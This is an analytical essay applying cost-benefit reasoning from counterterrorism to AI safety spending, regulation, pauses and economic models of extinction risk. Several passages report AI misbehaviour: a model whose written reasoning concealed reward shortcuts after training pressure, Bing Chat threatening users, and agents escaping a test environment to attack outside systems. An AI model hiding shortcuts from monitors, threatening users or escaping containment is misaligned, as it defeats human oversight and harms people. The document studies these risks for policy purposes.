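Suppose a safeguard stops 90 percent of the people who try to get help with a weapon from one company's AI model. If two-thirds of the people it stops get that help from another model, the safeguard has reduced the risk by only 30 percent (extension). The company can estimate the 90 percent by testing its own model, but the two-thirds depends on all the other models available, including those that anyone can download and modify. Requiring the safeguard at every developer can therefore reduce the risk more than using it at one company.

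### Estimates for AI safety research

Safety research lacks even an equivalent of the 90 percent figure. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, notes that nobody has measured how much such research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Economists who model this effect have to assume a figure, as Jones does for the effectiveness of spending. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan worked backward from other people's forecasts to get one.

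The model covers one AI company during a "takeoff period," from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything. The company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AIs more capable, and making them safer. More capable AIs are more dangerous. Safety research builds up knowledge, and each addition lowers the danger of every later AI by the same proportion.

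The AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI may develop, estimated that an 18-month takeoff at full speed would have a 75 percent chance of ending in a permanent loss of control over AI, and that strict regulation could lower this to 40 percent. Gan treated the regulation as a 12-month pause in which safety research continues with its usual 5 percent of compute. For the pause to have that effect, each month of research must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger, which leaves about 36 percent after twelve months.

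The 8.3 percent is therefore still a forecast. Gan acknowledges that the scenario's numbers are judgments, and someone who expected less from regulation would get a lower figure from the same equations.

What the model can show is how much depends on that figure. Gan tried ten versions of the safety technology and compared several rules, most of them set to delay development by up to a year:

- Compute floors reserve minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. In the main version, safety research gets 25 percent and work on more capable models only 7.7 percent.
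- A safety pause stops work on more capable models for a year and gives its compute to safety research.
- A risk ceiling makes the company slow down whenever the monthly danger would exceed a limit.
- A research lag makes the company use older models for its own AI research.

The table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowers the 75 percent chance of catastrophe in six of the versions. A minus sign means the rule makes a catastrophe more likely.

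| Version of the safety technology | Compute floors | Safety pause | Risk ceiling | Research lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 59 | 55 | 11 | 7 |
| Research a quarter as productive | 15 | 21 | −24 | −12 |
| Research 1.5 times as productive | 68 | 66 | 60 | 20 |
| Half of the knowledge carries over to the strongest models | 47 | 42 | −2 | 0 |
| A fifth of safety compute also makes models more capable | 59 | 49 | −24 | 7 |
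| Safety research speeds up as total compute grows | 71 | 68 | 74 | 36 |

Compute floors lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 percentage points in the worst version, to 60 percent, and by 71 points in the best, to 4 percent. In the proportionality test, that is a risk reduction of 20 to 95 percent. Most of that range comes from differences in how productive the research is.

Rules that put compute into safety research early help in every version. Rules that mainly slow development can do harm, because a company keeps running already dangerous models while it waits. If the research achieves little in that time, a low monthly risk over many months can add up to more than a higher risk over a few. In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, even the compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and the research lag raises it by 17.

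Some of the results in which a safety measure increases the risk depend on a modeling choice. Gan adjusted how dangerous the AI models were in each version so that full-speed development always carried a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With that adjustment, if research productivity is halved, the main version's risk ceiling raises that chance by about 7 percentage points. Without it, full-speed development would carry a 93.5 percent chance, and the same ceiling would lower it to 88.1 percent, though it would delay development by almost three years. The claim that a ceiling can backfire is therefore less well supported than the claim that its benefit is very uncertain.

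Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, used the same model to ask when safety research should take place and who should give up compute for it. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. If the company uses that compute to hold safety research at 14.8 percent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research and cuts back as its models improve, the chance falls to 51 percent. Starting with a larger share works better because early knowledge protects every later model. The company also has less compute at the start, so devoting a large share of it to safety research takes relatively little from customers.

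The same plan lowers a 25 percent chance of catastrophe to 14 percent, and a 5 percent chance to 2.6 percent. The plan roughly halves the underlying danger in all three cases, but the reductions are 32, 45 and 48 percent of the original risk. The percentage is smaller when the risk is high because a very likely catastrophe remains likely even after the danger is halved. An analyst who applies a percentage from a high-risk scenario to a small risk will therefore underestimate the benefit.

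Gan also looked for a single plan to adopt before anyone knows how well safety research works. Across ten versions where safety work does not also make models more capable, the chosen plan was at most 0.28 points worse than the best plan for that version. In the three versions where it does, the plan could be about 6 points worse at the 11.5 percent budget. Yet in one of the bad cases, where research is weak and transfers poorly, the plan still left the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent. As with the doors and the marshals, ranking the measures is easier than estimating how much each one reduces the risk.

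### Measures that can backfire

A measure that makes the harm more likely has a negative risk reduction. It has no break-even probability, because the more likely the catastrophe is, the more damage the measure does. Stewart and Mueller saw small versions of this problem in aviation. Passengers who think an air marshal is aboard may hesitate to tackle a hijacker, and a hardened cockpit door protects hijackers who slip in while it is open.

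*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training penalty that appeared to reduce a model's shortcuts but made them harder to detect. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for bad behavior. Google had a penalty for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied it to this reasoning in one training run. Shortcuts that the model discussed in its reasoning fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the penalty by the written reasoning alone would have counted it as a success. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

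In theory, rules can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which rises with safety.

Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each company adds half a unit, so the product has a safety level of 1. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.8 alone. The developer's profit then rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

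Requiring the developer to supply half a unit as well would restore the original level, and requiring the specialist to reach more than 1 would raise it. Laufer and colleagues also found that well-chosen standards for both companies can improve safety and leave both better off. In their model, whether a rule improves safety depends on which company it covers and how strict it is. They did not test the result on real companies, and it assumes that customers pay more for safety, which may not be true of protection against rare catastrophes.

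The possibility of backfiring matters most for programs that seem to need only a tiny effect to justify their cost. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction by AI at about 1 in 20,500 a year, which makes the expected loss $166 billion a year, even counting only American lives. A program that costs $1 billion a year would break even by removing 0.6 percent of that risk (extension). But if the program is as likely to raise the risk by 1 percent as to lower it by 1 percent, its expected benefit is zero. A supporter who says that any serious effort should remove 0.6 percent therefore needs evidence that the program lowers the risk on balance, even if nobody can say by how much.

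### Testing on today's models

The hardest problem is that developers can test a measure only on models that exist, while the greatest danger may come from stronger ones. In the main version of Gan's analysis, all safety knowledge keeps its value as models improve. A year-long safety pause works best there at the start of the takeoff, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the knowledge loses its value along the way, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time for the pause is nine months into the takeoff, and it cuts the chance only to 27 percent.

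Fading knowledge also makes it harder for a regulator to keep its guarantees. Gan considered a regulator that wants to guarantee both a limit on the monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. Under Gan's proposed strategy, the company does only safety research for a year and then resumes development. To meet both guarantees this way, research must be at least 69 percent as productive as the main estimate, or at least 107 percent if half of the knowledge fades.

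A measure's success is also hard to observe. By 2008, air marshals had made 59 arrests since 2001, none of them related to terrorism. The record would look the same whether the marshals had deterred every hijacker or there had been none to deter. The behavior detection officers who watched airport passengers for signs of bad intentions had apparently never found a terrorist either, but there was better evidence about whether their method worked. Congress's auditors reviewed more than 400 studies and found that people detect deception about as well as chance, or slightly better.

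Airports can test some layers of security directly by sending people through with hidden weapons or fake bombs. Experts estimate that checkpoints detect 50 to 85 percent of threats, but government testers found that screeners often missed concealed bombs. AI companies can similarly test their safeguards against misuse by paying people to try to defeat them. For loss of control, the relevant test would involve a system more capable than any that now exists, so a company could run it only after building that system.

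Developers could still measure how quickly protection fades by applying a safeguard designed for one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and recording how much of its effect remains. Results from several generations would replace one of Gan's assumptions with data. They would be a good guide to the next model only if its abilities improved modestly rather than jumped.

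## What AI safety measures cost

Cost should be the easiest term in the proportionality test to estimate because people are already paying it, but budgets may not include all of it. More than a third of the counterterrorism cost that Mueller and Stewart found was not in any security budget.

### The trillion-dollar table

Mueller and Stewart estimated that domestic security cost the United States an extra $690 billion in direct spending from 2001 to 2011, in 2010 dollars, plus $417 billion in what they called opportunity costs. The last column of the table extends their list to AI.

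| Counterterrorism cost | 2001–11 | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | $360 billion | Public AI safety institutes and research grants |
| Federal intelligence | $110 billion | Government monitoring of AI threats |
| State and local governments | $110 billion | State regulators |
| Private companies' security | $110 billion | Developers' safety staff, computing and compliance work |
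| Terrorism insurance premiums | $40 billion | Insurance against harm from AI |
| Passengers' time at airport screening | $100 billion | Users' time lost to refusals and checks |
| Extra road deaths among people avoiding airports | $32 billion | Harm to people who switch to less safe models or wait longer for a treatment |
| Lost output and consumer welfare | $245 billion | Products that companies delay or never launch |

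The roughly 500 extra road deaths a year are the clearest example of a hidden cost, because the agency that ran the checkpoints included none of them in its accounts.

Lost output is the largest hidden cost and the hardest to verify, because it depends on how much the economy would have produced without the security rules. "Opportunity costs" is a loose label for these hidden costs as a group, since an insurance premium is ordinary spending and insurers return some of that money by paying claims.

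Mueller and Stewart still left out several costs. They did not count an estimated 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, when many people who were afraid to fly drove instead. They also left out the crimes that became easier while the police concentrated on terrorism, and the damage from Hurricane Katrina that a less distracted Department of Homeland Security might have reduced. These omissions don't weaken an argument that the spending fails the test, because including them would only add to its costs. But anyone trying to show that AI safety measures pass has to count every cost they can find.

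### What donors, governments and companies spend

Charitable donors publish the most detailed figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. These total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety research, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

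The $1.85 billion figure is rough. About $650 million of it comes from four funders whose numbers are targets or estimates. One is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates its giving at $250 million, but by November 1 the foundation had not published a list of the grants. Some money also appears twice in the total because it passes through two funders. Commitments can also cover more than one year. Coefficient Giving, for example, promised $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

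Funders also define safety differently. The OpenAI Foundation's program covers the effects of AI on young people as well as defenses against biological and cyber threats. Counting only research on controlling AI systems would give a much smaller total.

Government figures also depend on what counts as AI safety. Britain's science department, DSIT, planned to give the country's AI Security Institute £60 million (about $80 million) a year until 2029–30. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, without saying over how many years. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* put that at $161 million. The same package included £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defense, so its AI safety total is either £120 million or £415 million, depending on whether those count.

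Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on making it safe. The institute's original £240 million came from a £2 billion AI plan that also paid for a twentyfold expansion of public research computing (Civil Service World, *Spending Review*). In the United States, a House committee advanced a bill in June to put the federal AI standards center into law and authorize its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A month later, the government pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in publicly backed science (Kovac, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, 2026).

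Developers' spending on their own safety work is the largest gap in the figures. They publish little about it, and it is unclear what should count, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. The leading developers and some charities jointly fund outside research, but Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts that fund at just over $10 million since late 2023. If developers together employed 2,000 people on safety, at a yearly cost of $1 million each including computing, they would spend $2 billion a year, about as much as all the donors give. The true figure could be several times higher or lower.

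| Spending | Amount | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Donors, 2025 | $570 million | Some grants are private |
| Donors, 2026 | $1.85 billion | Targets, double counting, grants that cover several years |
| UK AI Security Institute | $80 million a year, plus $161 million | No period given for the extra money |
| Developers' own safety work | Perhaps $2 billion a year | An illustration, not a measurement |
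| Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, 2025 | Roughly $400 billion | Includes ordinary cloud services |
| Increase in homeland security spending after 9/11 | $75 billion a year | Leaves out most hidden costs |

In 2025 the four technology companies spent about $700 on buildings and equipment for every dollar that donors gave to AI safety. This ratio exaggerates the gap, because much of that equipment serves customers rather than making AI more capable. The ratio also doesn't mean that safety spending is too low, since a city may rightly spend far less on its fire department than on its buildings.

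Donors and the British institute together spend about $2 billion a year on AI safety, less than 3 percent of the $75 billion spent on counterterrorism. If that $2 billion removed 1 percent of the extinction risk, it would break even at a yearly extinction chance of about 1 in 17,000, counting only American lives. If the true cost were three times as high, the break-even chance would be about 1 in 5,700 (extension). The break-even chance depends much more on whether the work removes 1 percent of the risk or 0.01 percent than on a tripling of cost.

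Opportunity cost gives a skeptic a stronger argument, because Coefficient Giving also funds global health. At the rate Lomborg's experts gave for immunization and nutrition, $1 billion would save more than 750,000 lives. To save as many people alive today on average, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 11,000. That is 2.5 percent of the AI extinction risk by 2100 that Karger's superforecasters estimated, or 0.3 percent of the AI experts' estimate (extension). A donor who agrees with the superforecasters could reasonably fund immunization and nutrition instead.

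### Complying with AI laws

Estimates of what a law will cost usually come from people with a stake in it. The European Commission, which proposed the EU's AI Act, estimated in 2021 that compliance would cost businesses €100 million to €500 million by 2025. This was up to 4 or 5 percent of investment in "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, and checking compliance would add another 2 to 5 percent. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated the cost at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent.

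The larger figure is at least 60 times the smaller one. Researchers who had worked on the study behind the Commission's estimate replied that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely and ignored precautions that companies would take anyway. Both estimates also predate the duties the EU added for general-purpose models, the part of the law most relevant to an AI catastrophe, so neither helps much in estimating the cost of that part.

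California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires outside audits. The closest available guide to the cost is an estimate for a different rule, a proposed federal reporting requirement for powerful AI models. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calculated that it could take up to 1,140 hours per business, or $228,000 at $200 an hour. Even if each of the three state laws took ten times as much work, a developer would pay about $7 million a year (extension). Audits could raise that figure considerably, since auditors need skilled staff and access to the models.

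Critics of such laws reply that the costs accumulate. If all 50 states passed laws that differed enough to need separate work, each developer would spend $114 million a year under the same assumptions. Most of that money would pay for repeating the same work in different formats, which is a better argument for one national rule than for having no rule.

### What a delay costs

The cost of a delay never appears in a company's accounts, because it consists of benefits that arrive later. Suppose a government halts the training of stronger AI models for a year. The cost can be estimated in four steps:

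1. Estimate the yearly benefit of the AI that the halt holds back. Suppose it would lead to a treatment that saves 100,000 American lives a year.
2. Estimate how much later the benefit arrives. Trials and approval take time whatever AI can do, so a one-year halt may delay the treatment by only six months.
3. Multiply the two. Six months' delay costs 50,000 lives, or $500 billion at $10 million each.
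4. Divide by the loss from the catastrophe. With $3.4 quadrillion for American lives, the halt breaks even if it lowers the total chance of extinction by about 1 in 6,800 (extension).

If the halt delayed the hypothetical treatment, it would cost 250 times as much as donors and the British institute together spend in a year. A halt that delayed no important treatment would cost far less, though it would still postpone growth in people's incomes.

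The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that waiting is expensive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks that superintelligent AI could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and aging. He compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. If people now have an average of 40 years left, and rejuvenation would give them 1,400, then launching superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy whenever:

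(1 − chance that it kills everyone) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any chance below 97 percent, but that limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same formula would give 33 percent.

The choice is usually between launching an AI system now and launching it later, when safety research has made the launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the best delay is typically no more than a few years. It is short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon falls, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Giving less weight to benefits in the distant future makes the best delay longer. Bostrom often favors developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

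A simple version of this reasoning uses only the death rate, which is about 0.8 percent of the world's population each year. Even if superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year is worthwhile if the delay lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points (extension).

This threshold counts only people alive today, a focus that the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds uncharacteristic of Bostrom. Bostrom (2003) had counted future generations and concluded that lowering the risk of permanent ruin by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Most of the difference between that figure and a few years comes from whether future lives are counted.

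### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones values a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in a given year is as bad as losing 6 percent of that year's consumption. If each year of using advanced AI carries that risk but raises consumption by 10 percent, society should use it. At a risk of 2 percent a year, the equivalent loss is 12 percent, which exceeds the gain, so society should stop at once.

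As people become richer, they value an extra dollar less and an extra year of life more, so they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. If risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

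Jones then considers a single gamble in which society either adopts AI and faces the whole risk at once, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2 percent a year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited wealth at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
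| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, which Jones considers more realistic than 1, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar result for any risk aversion above 1, in a model where the danger grows as people become richer. Medical advances can justify more risk because longer life and extinction risk are measured in the same units. A person who expects AI to let them live 200 years instead of 100 has much more reason to accept the risk.

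An estimate of the cost of delay should therefore focus on lives saved and treat extra income as secondary. By this measure, the argument against delay is strong if the delayed system would speed up medicine, but weak if it would mainly produce better advertising.

The figures in the last column are still a poor guide to the cost of a short pause, because they compare adopting AI with never adopting it, while a one-year pause postpones the medical benefits by a year at most. Jones calls the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up," and notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the danger. Houlden (2024) added this possibility to the model and, after correcting an error in the code in 2025, found that pausing was sometimes the best choice.

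The law professor John McGinnis thinks governments should not regulate AI to prevent existential threats. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI’s Existential Threat* (2022), he argues that regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would hold back harmless work as well. He also argues that a country that restricted research might fall behind hostile ones, and that an international ban would fail because nobody could verify compliance. He favors subsidizing AI that poses no existential threat, partly because this would build knowledge of the dangers.

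McGinnis's point about regulators is persuasive against a ban on particular kinds of research, which would impose the full cost of delay with no assurance of removing the risk. It is less persuasive against a duty to test finished models or report accidents, because officials don't need to predict where research will lead to enforce one. McGinnis also based his case partly on the premise that the risks were neither imminent nor probable. That premise is much weaker now, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022, and agents have escaped a test environment and attacked outside systems. His subsidies are also an AI safety measure and would have to pass the same cost-benefit test.

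### Costs that are hard to price

Some costs of AI safety measures have no obvious price, like the inconvenience to a traveler whom the no-fly list wrongly identifies as a threat. Four of them matter most:

- **Weaker competition.** A $7 million compliance bill is trivial for a giant company but would take more than a third of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. Exempting small developers avoids this, although some dangerous models may then escape the rule.
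- **Concentrated power.** If only a few approved companies may build the strongest systems, those companies and the officials who approve them gain a great deal of influence. Manifund describes a German fund that lists concentrated power among the AI dangers it wants people to work on, so a licensing rule could reduce one risk and increase another.
- **Secrecy.** Keeping a model's inner workings from thieves also keeps them from independent researchers who might find faults.
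- **Lost privacy.** Catching people who misuse AI may require companies to monitor private conversations. If 100 million users would each pay $10 a year to avoid that, the cost is $1 billion a year (extension).

Leaving out costs that nobody has priced, such as lost privacy or competition, treats them as zero, which is certainly wrong. Break-even analysis can include them. If a measure costs $2 billion and averts an expected $10 billion of harm each year, it passes the test unless the unpriced costs exceed $8 billion a year. An official can then judge whether they could plausibly be that large. Concentrated power is the hardest of these costs to judge, because it might be permanent and nobody has a defensible figure for it.

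### Paying for information

Disclosure rules avoid most of these costs. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules that require them to document and report it. They agree that governments need evidence, but argue that postponing transparency rules until there is more evidence makes that evidence harder to get. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so other developers could not learn from it.

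Casper and colleagues also warn that companies facing regulation benefit from calls for more research, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s. They found that five of the 17 signatories of one article calling for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to check the signatories' claims carefully, but the claims could still be true. The tobacco comparison also does not show that AI is dangerous, since a company would resist pointless rules as well as useful ones.

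The expected value of the reports that disclosure laws require is the chance that they change a decision multiplied by the gain from deciding better. Suppose ten developers each pay $7 million a year to comply. If the reports give governments a 1 percent chance each year of avoiding a $10 billion mistake, they are worth $100 million a year and cost $70 million (extension). The mistake could be missing a danger or adopting an expensive rule against a danger that does not exist, so skeptics about AI risk have as much reason to want the reports as anyone else.

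Counterterrorism officials often decided without such information. Mueller and Stewart found no sign of a cost-benefit study for the full-body scanners that the Department of Homeland Security began installing at airports in 2010, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year.

Disclosure can still have drawbacks beyond the expense of the paperwork. A detailed incident report may show attackers how to repeat the incident, and lawyers may advise staff not to write down problems that the company would then have to reveal. Governments also need people who can understand the reports and act on them, and their salaries are part of the cost of the law.

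## Economic models that run the whole calculation for AI

Mueller and Stewart asked whether an existing budget was worth the money. Economists who study AI more often ask how large a safety budget should be, or how much risk a society should accept before it refuses to build the technology. The best-known calculations all conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety, but some of their figures are arithmetically wrong.

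### How Jones sets up the choice

Jones imagines a person who divides their income between consumption and mitigation, which means anything that lowers the chance of extinction. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. A dollar spent on mitigation is a dollar the person cannot enjoy now, but it makes them slightly more likely to live out the rest of their life. They should keep spending until the last dollar does no more good than it would have done as consumption. Jones rearranges this condition into a formula for *s*, the share of income that should go to mitigation:

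s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. It is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year.

Jones first uses numbers he regards as low. He takes the risk as 1 percent and effectiveness as 0.01, which means that doubling the spending would lower a 1 percent risk only to about 0.993 percent. The result is:

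0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these figures, it could be best to spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP on mitigation.

The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve on which each additional dollar removes less risk than the last. Jones solves the model for one set of baseline inputs, then uses Monte Carlo simulation to solve it for 10 million random combinations of inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
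|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without mitigation | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

Risk aversion is 2 throughout, and future generations count for nothing. With the baseline inputs, the curve is:

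risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5<sup>n</sup>

Here n is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The model's best budget is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This is far above 1.8 percent mainly because mitigation is more effective under the curve than in Jones's rough estimate (0.275 at the best budget, rather than 0.01). If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best budget falls to 8.3 percent of GDP, and if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 percent.

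Across the simulations, the best budget averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in 33.1 percent of runs, at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent, and between those levels in fewer than 2 percent. Small budgets are rarely best because, on Jones's curve, the second billion dollars works almost as well as the first, so if any spending is worthwhile, much more usually is too.

These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the chances that each budget is right. Nobody has measured how much risk spending a year's GDP would remove, and the range of 0 to 99 percent covers almost every possible value.

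### When the best budget is zero

The model recommends spending nothing when even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. To find that point, Jones works out what removing all the removable risk would be worth. An average American aged 40 will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, and after a small discount for the wait, those years are worth about 120 years of consumption. The removable risk is half of 1 percent, so removing it is worth 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones treats consumption and GDP as equal here. The best budget is zero if:

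share removed by a year's GDP × number of years × worth of removing the risk < 1

The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. The result falls to 0.3 if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, and to 0.6 if mitigation is five times less effective. Either change reduces the best budget from 15.8 percent of GDP to zero.

The "number of years" in this condition is handled incorrectly. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, but removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year, and this spending removes just two-thirds of it. The model still yields this level of spending because it counts ten years of risk reduction but only one year of lost consumption.

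Jones gives the figures for a simpler check in slides from August 2025. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, this reduction is worth $25,000 per person and costs about $85,000 per person.

When the model includes the cost of all ten years, the number of years cancels out of the condition. The baseline then gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or about 0.4 without Jones's rounding of the effectiveness term. The first dollar returns about 40 cents, so the best budget is zero. With the same correction, the best budget is also zero in roughly 85 percent of the simulated runs. That share falls to about half in Jones's version where the risk could be as high as 10 percent.

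A result from computer security supports the same conclusion. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2002 proof by Gordon and Loeb that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. In Jones's baseline, the expected loss is 1.2 years of GDP, so the limit would be about 4.4 percent of GDP a year if spread over ten years.

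The correction weakens Jones's figures more than his general argument. The published 15.8 percent is correct for a 10 percent risk of extinction within the decade, and 8.3 percent is correct for a 5 percent risk. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. Spread over ten years, the rough estimate of 1.8 percent becomes 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or about $56 billion, which is still many times what donors and the British government spend.

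Jones's curve may also be too pessimistic about small budgets. It implies that the first $1 billion would remove only about one part in 90,000 of the risk. People who think a few good tests could catch a dangerous model before its release will expect much more from that money, though those who think nobody knows how to control such a model will expect nothing. In the slides, Jones says $100 billion a year is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that budget would have to remove about 3 percent of a 1 percent risk to break even (extension), but on Jones's curve it would remove only about 1 percent of that risk.

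The abstract of the published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios. Jones repeated that figure, more than $310 billion a year, when Gilson interviewed him in January 2026. According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of one of his articles, Jones took leave from Stanford and became a paid employee of Anthropic on June 30, 2026. He had published the model more than a year earlier.

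### What Covid-19 shows

Jones supports his result by comparing AI to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a risk of death of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

The sacrifice was probably worth it. It cost about $3,400 per person at today's incomes. At $10 million per life, it would break even if it prevented about a ninth as many deaths as occurred. Most victims were old, and if each death is valued only by the 14.5 years of life the average victim lost, it would have to prevent about a third as many (extension).

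But the comparison is much weaker support for a large AI budget:

- The economic loss was concentrated in about a year. Spread over ten years, it would be 0.4 percent of GDP a year.
- Nobody chose the 4 percent as a budget. Much of it came from people who stayed at home because they were afraid of a virus that was already killing their neighbors.
- People knew what to do. Keeping away from others reduces infections, but nobody has shown that any measure reduces the chance of extinction by AI.
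- The 0.3 percent is the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it does not show how much risk the precautions removed.

Jones accepts that there is little sense in which the 4 percent was optimal. He, Hall and Klenow had earlier estimated that it would be worth sacrificing 28 percent to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent. He now concludes only that large spending is easy to justify when it prevents many deaths.

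Society's spending on protection against asteroids suggests a much lower value per life. When Jones presented the paper at a conference, the economist Judy Chevalier worked backward from that spending and got about $750,000, as Gans reports in *i think we will be ok*. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $7,500 per person instead of $100,000. However, the asteroid budget may be too small. In their work on terrorism, Mueller and Stewart argue at length that what governments spend is a poor guide to what protection is worth.

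Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference, thinks the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. In Jones's model, income grows at the same rate however much people spend on mitigation. If mitigation means slowing AI, a cost-benefit test also has to count the lost growth and delayed medical treatments. In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers is less worried about the economic loss. He points out that all the money invested in AI amounts to only a year or two of ordinary GDP growth, and says Americans should be a little more comfortable with losing that bet. His comparison covers the money already invested, but not the future medical advances that might be lost if AI is slowed.

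Another criticism is that such models assume the danger whose cost they estimate. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) notes that Jones's work takes for granted that a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people. Gans argues that an AI would have no reason to kill people who find it useful and do not threaten it. These arguments support a lower probability, and Jones's formula works with any probability. They also apply only to loss of control, while Jones's 1 percent probability covers people using AI to kill as well.

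### A package for pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Shulman and Thornley use a method much closer to Mueller and Stewart's. They take a list of measures, estimate its cost and benefit, and check which is larger. For the risk, they start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for a full-scale nuclear war. They then convert these to one American's risk over ten years:

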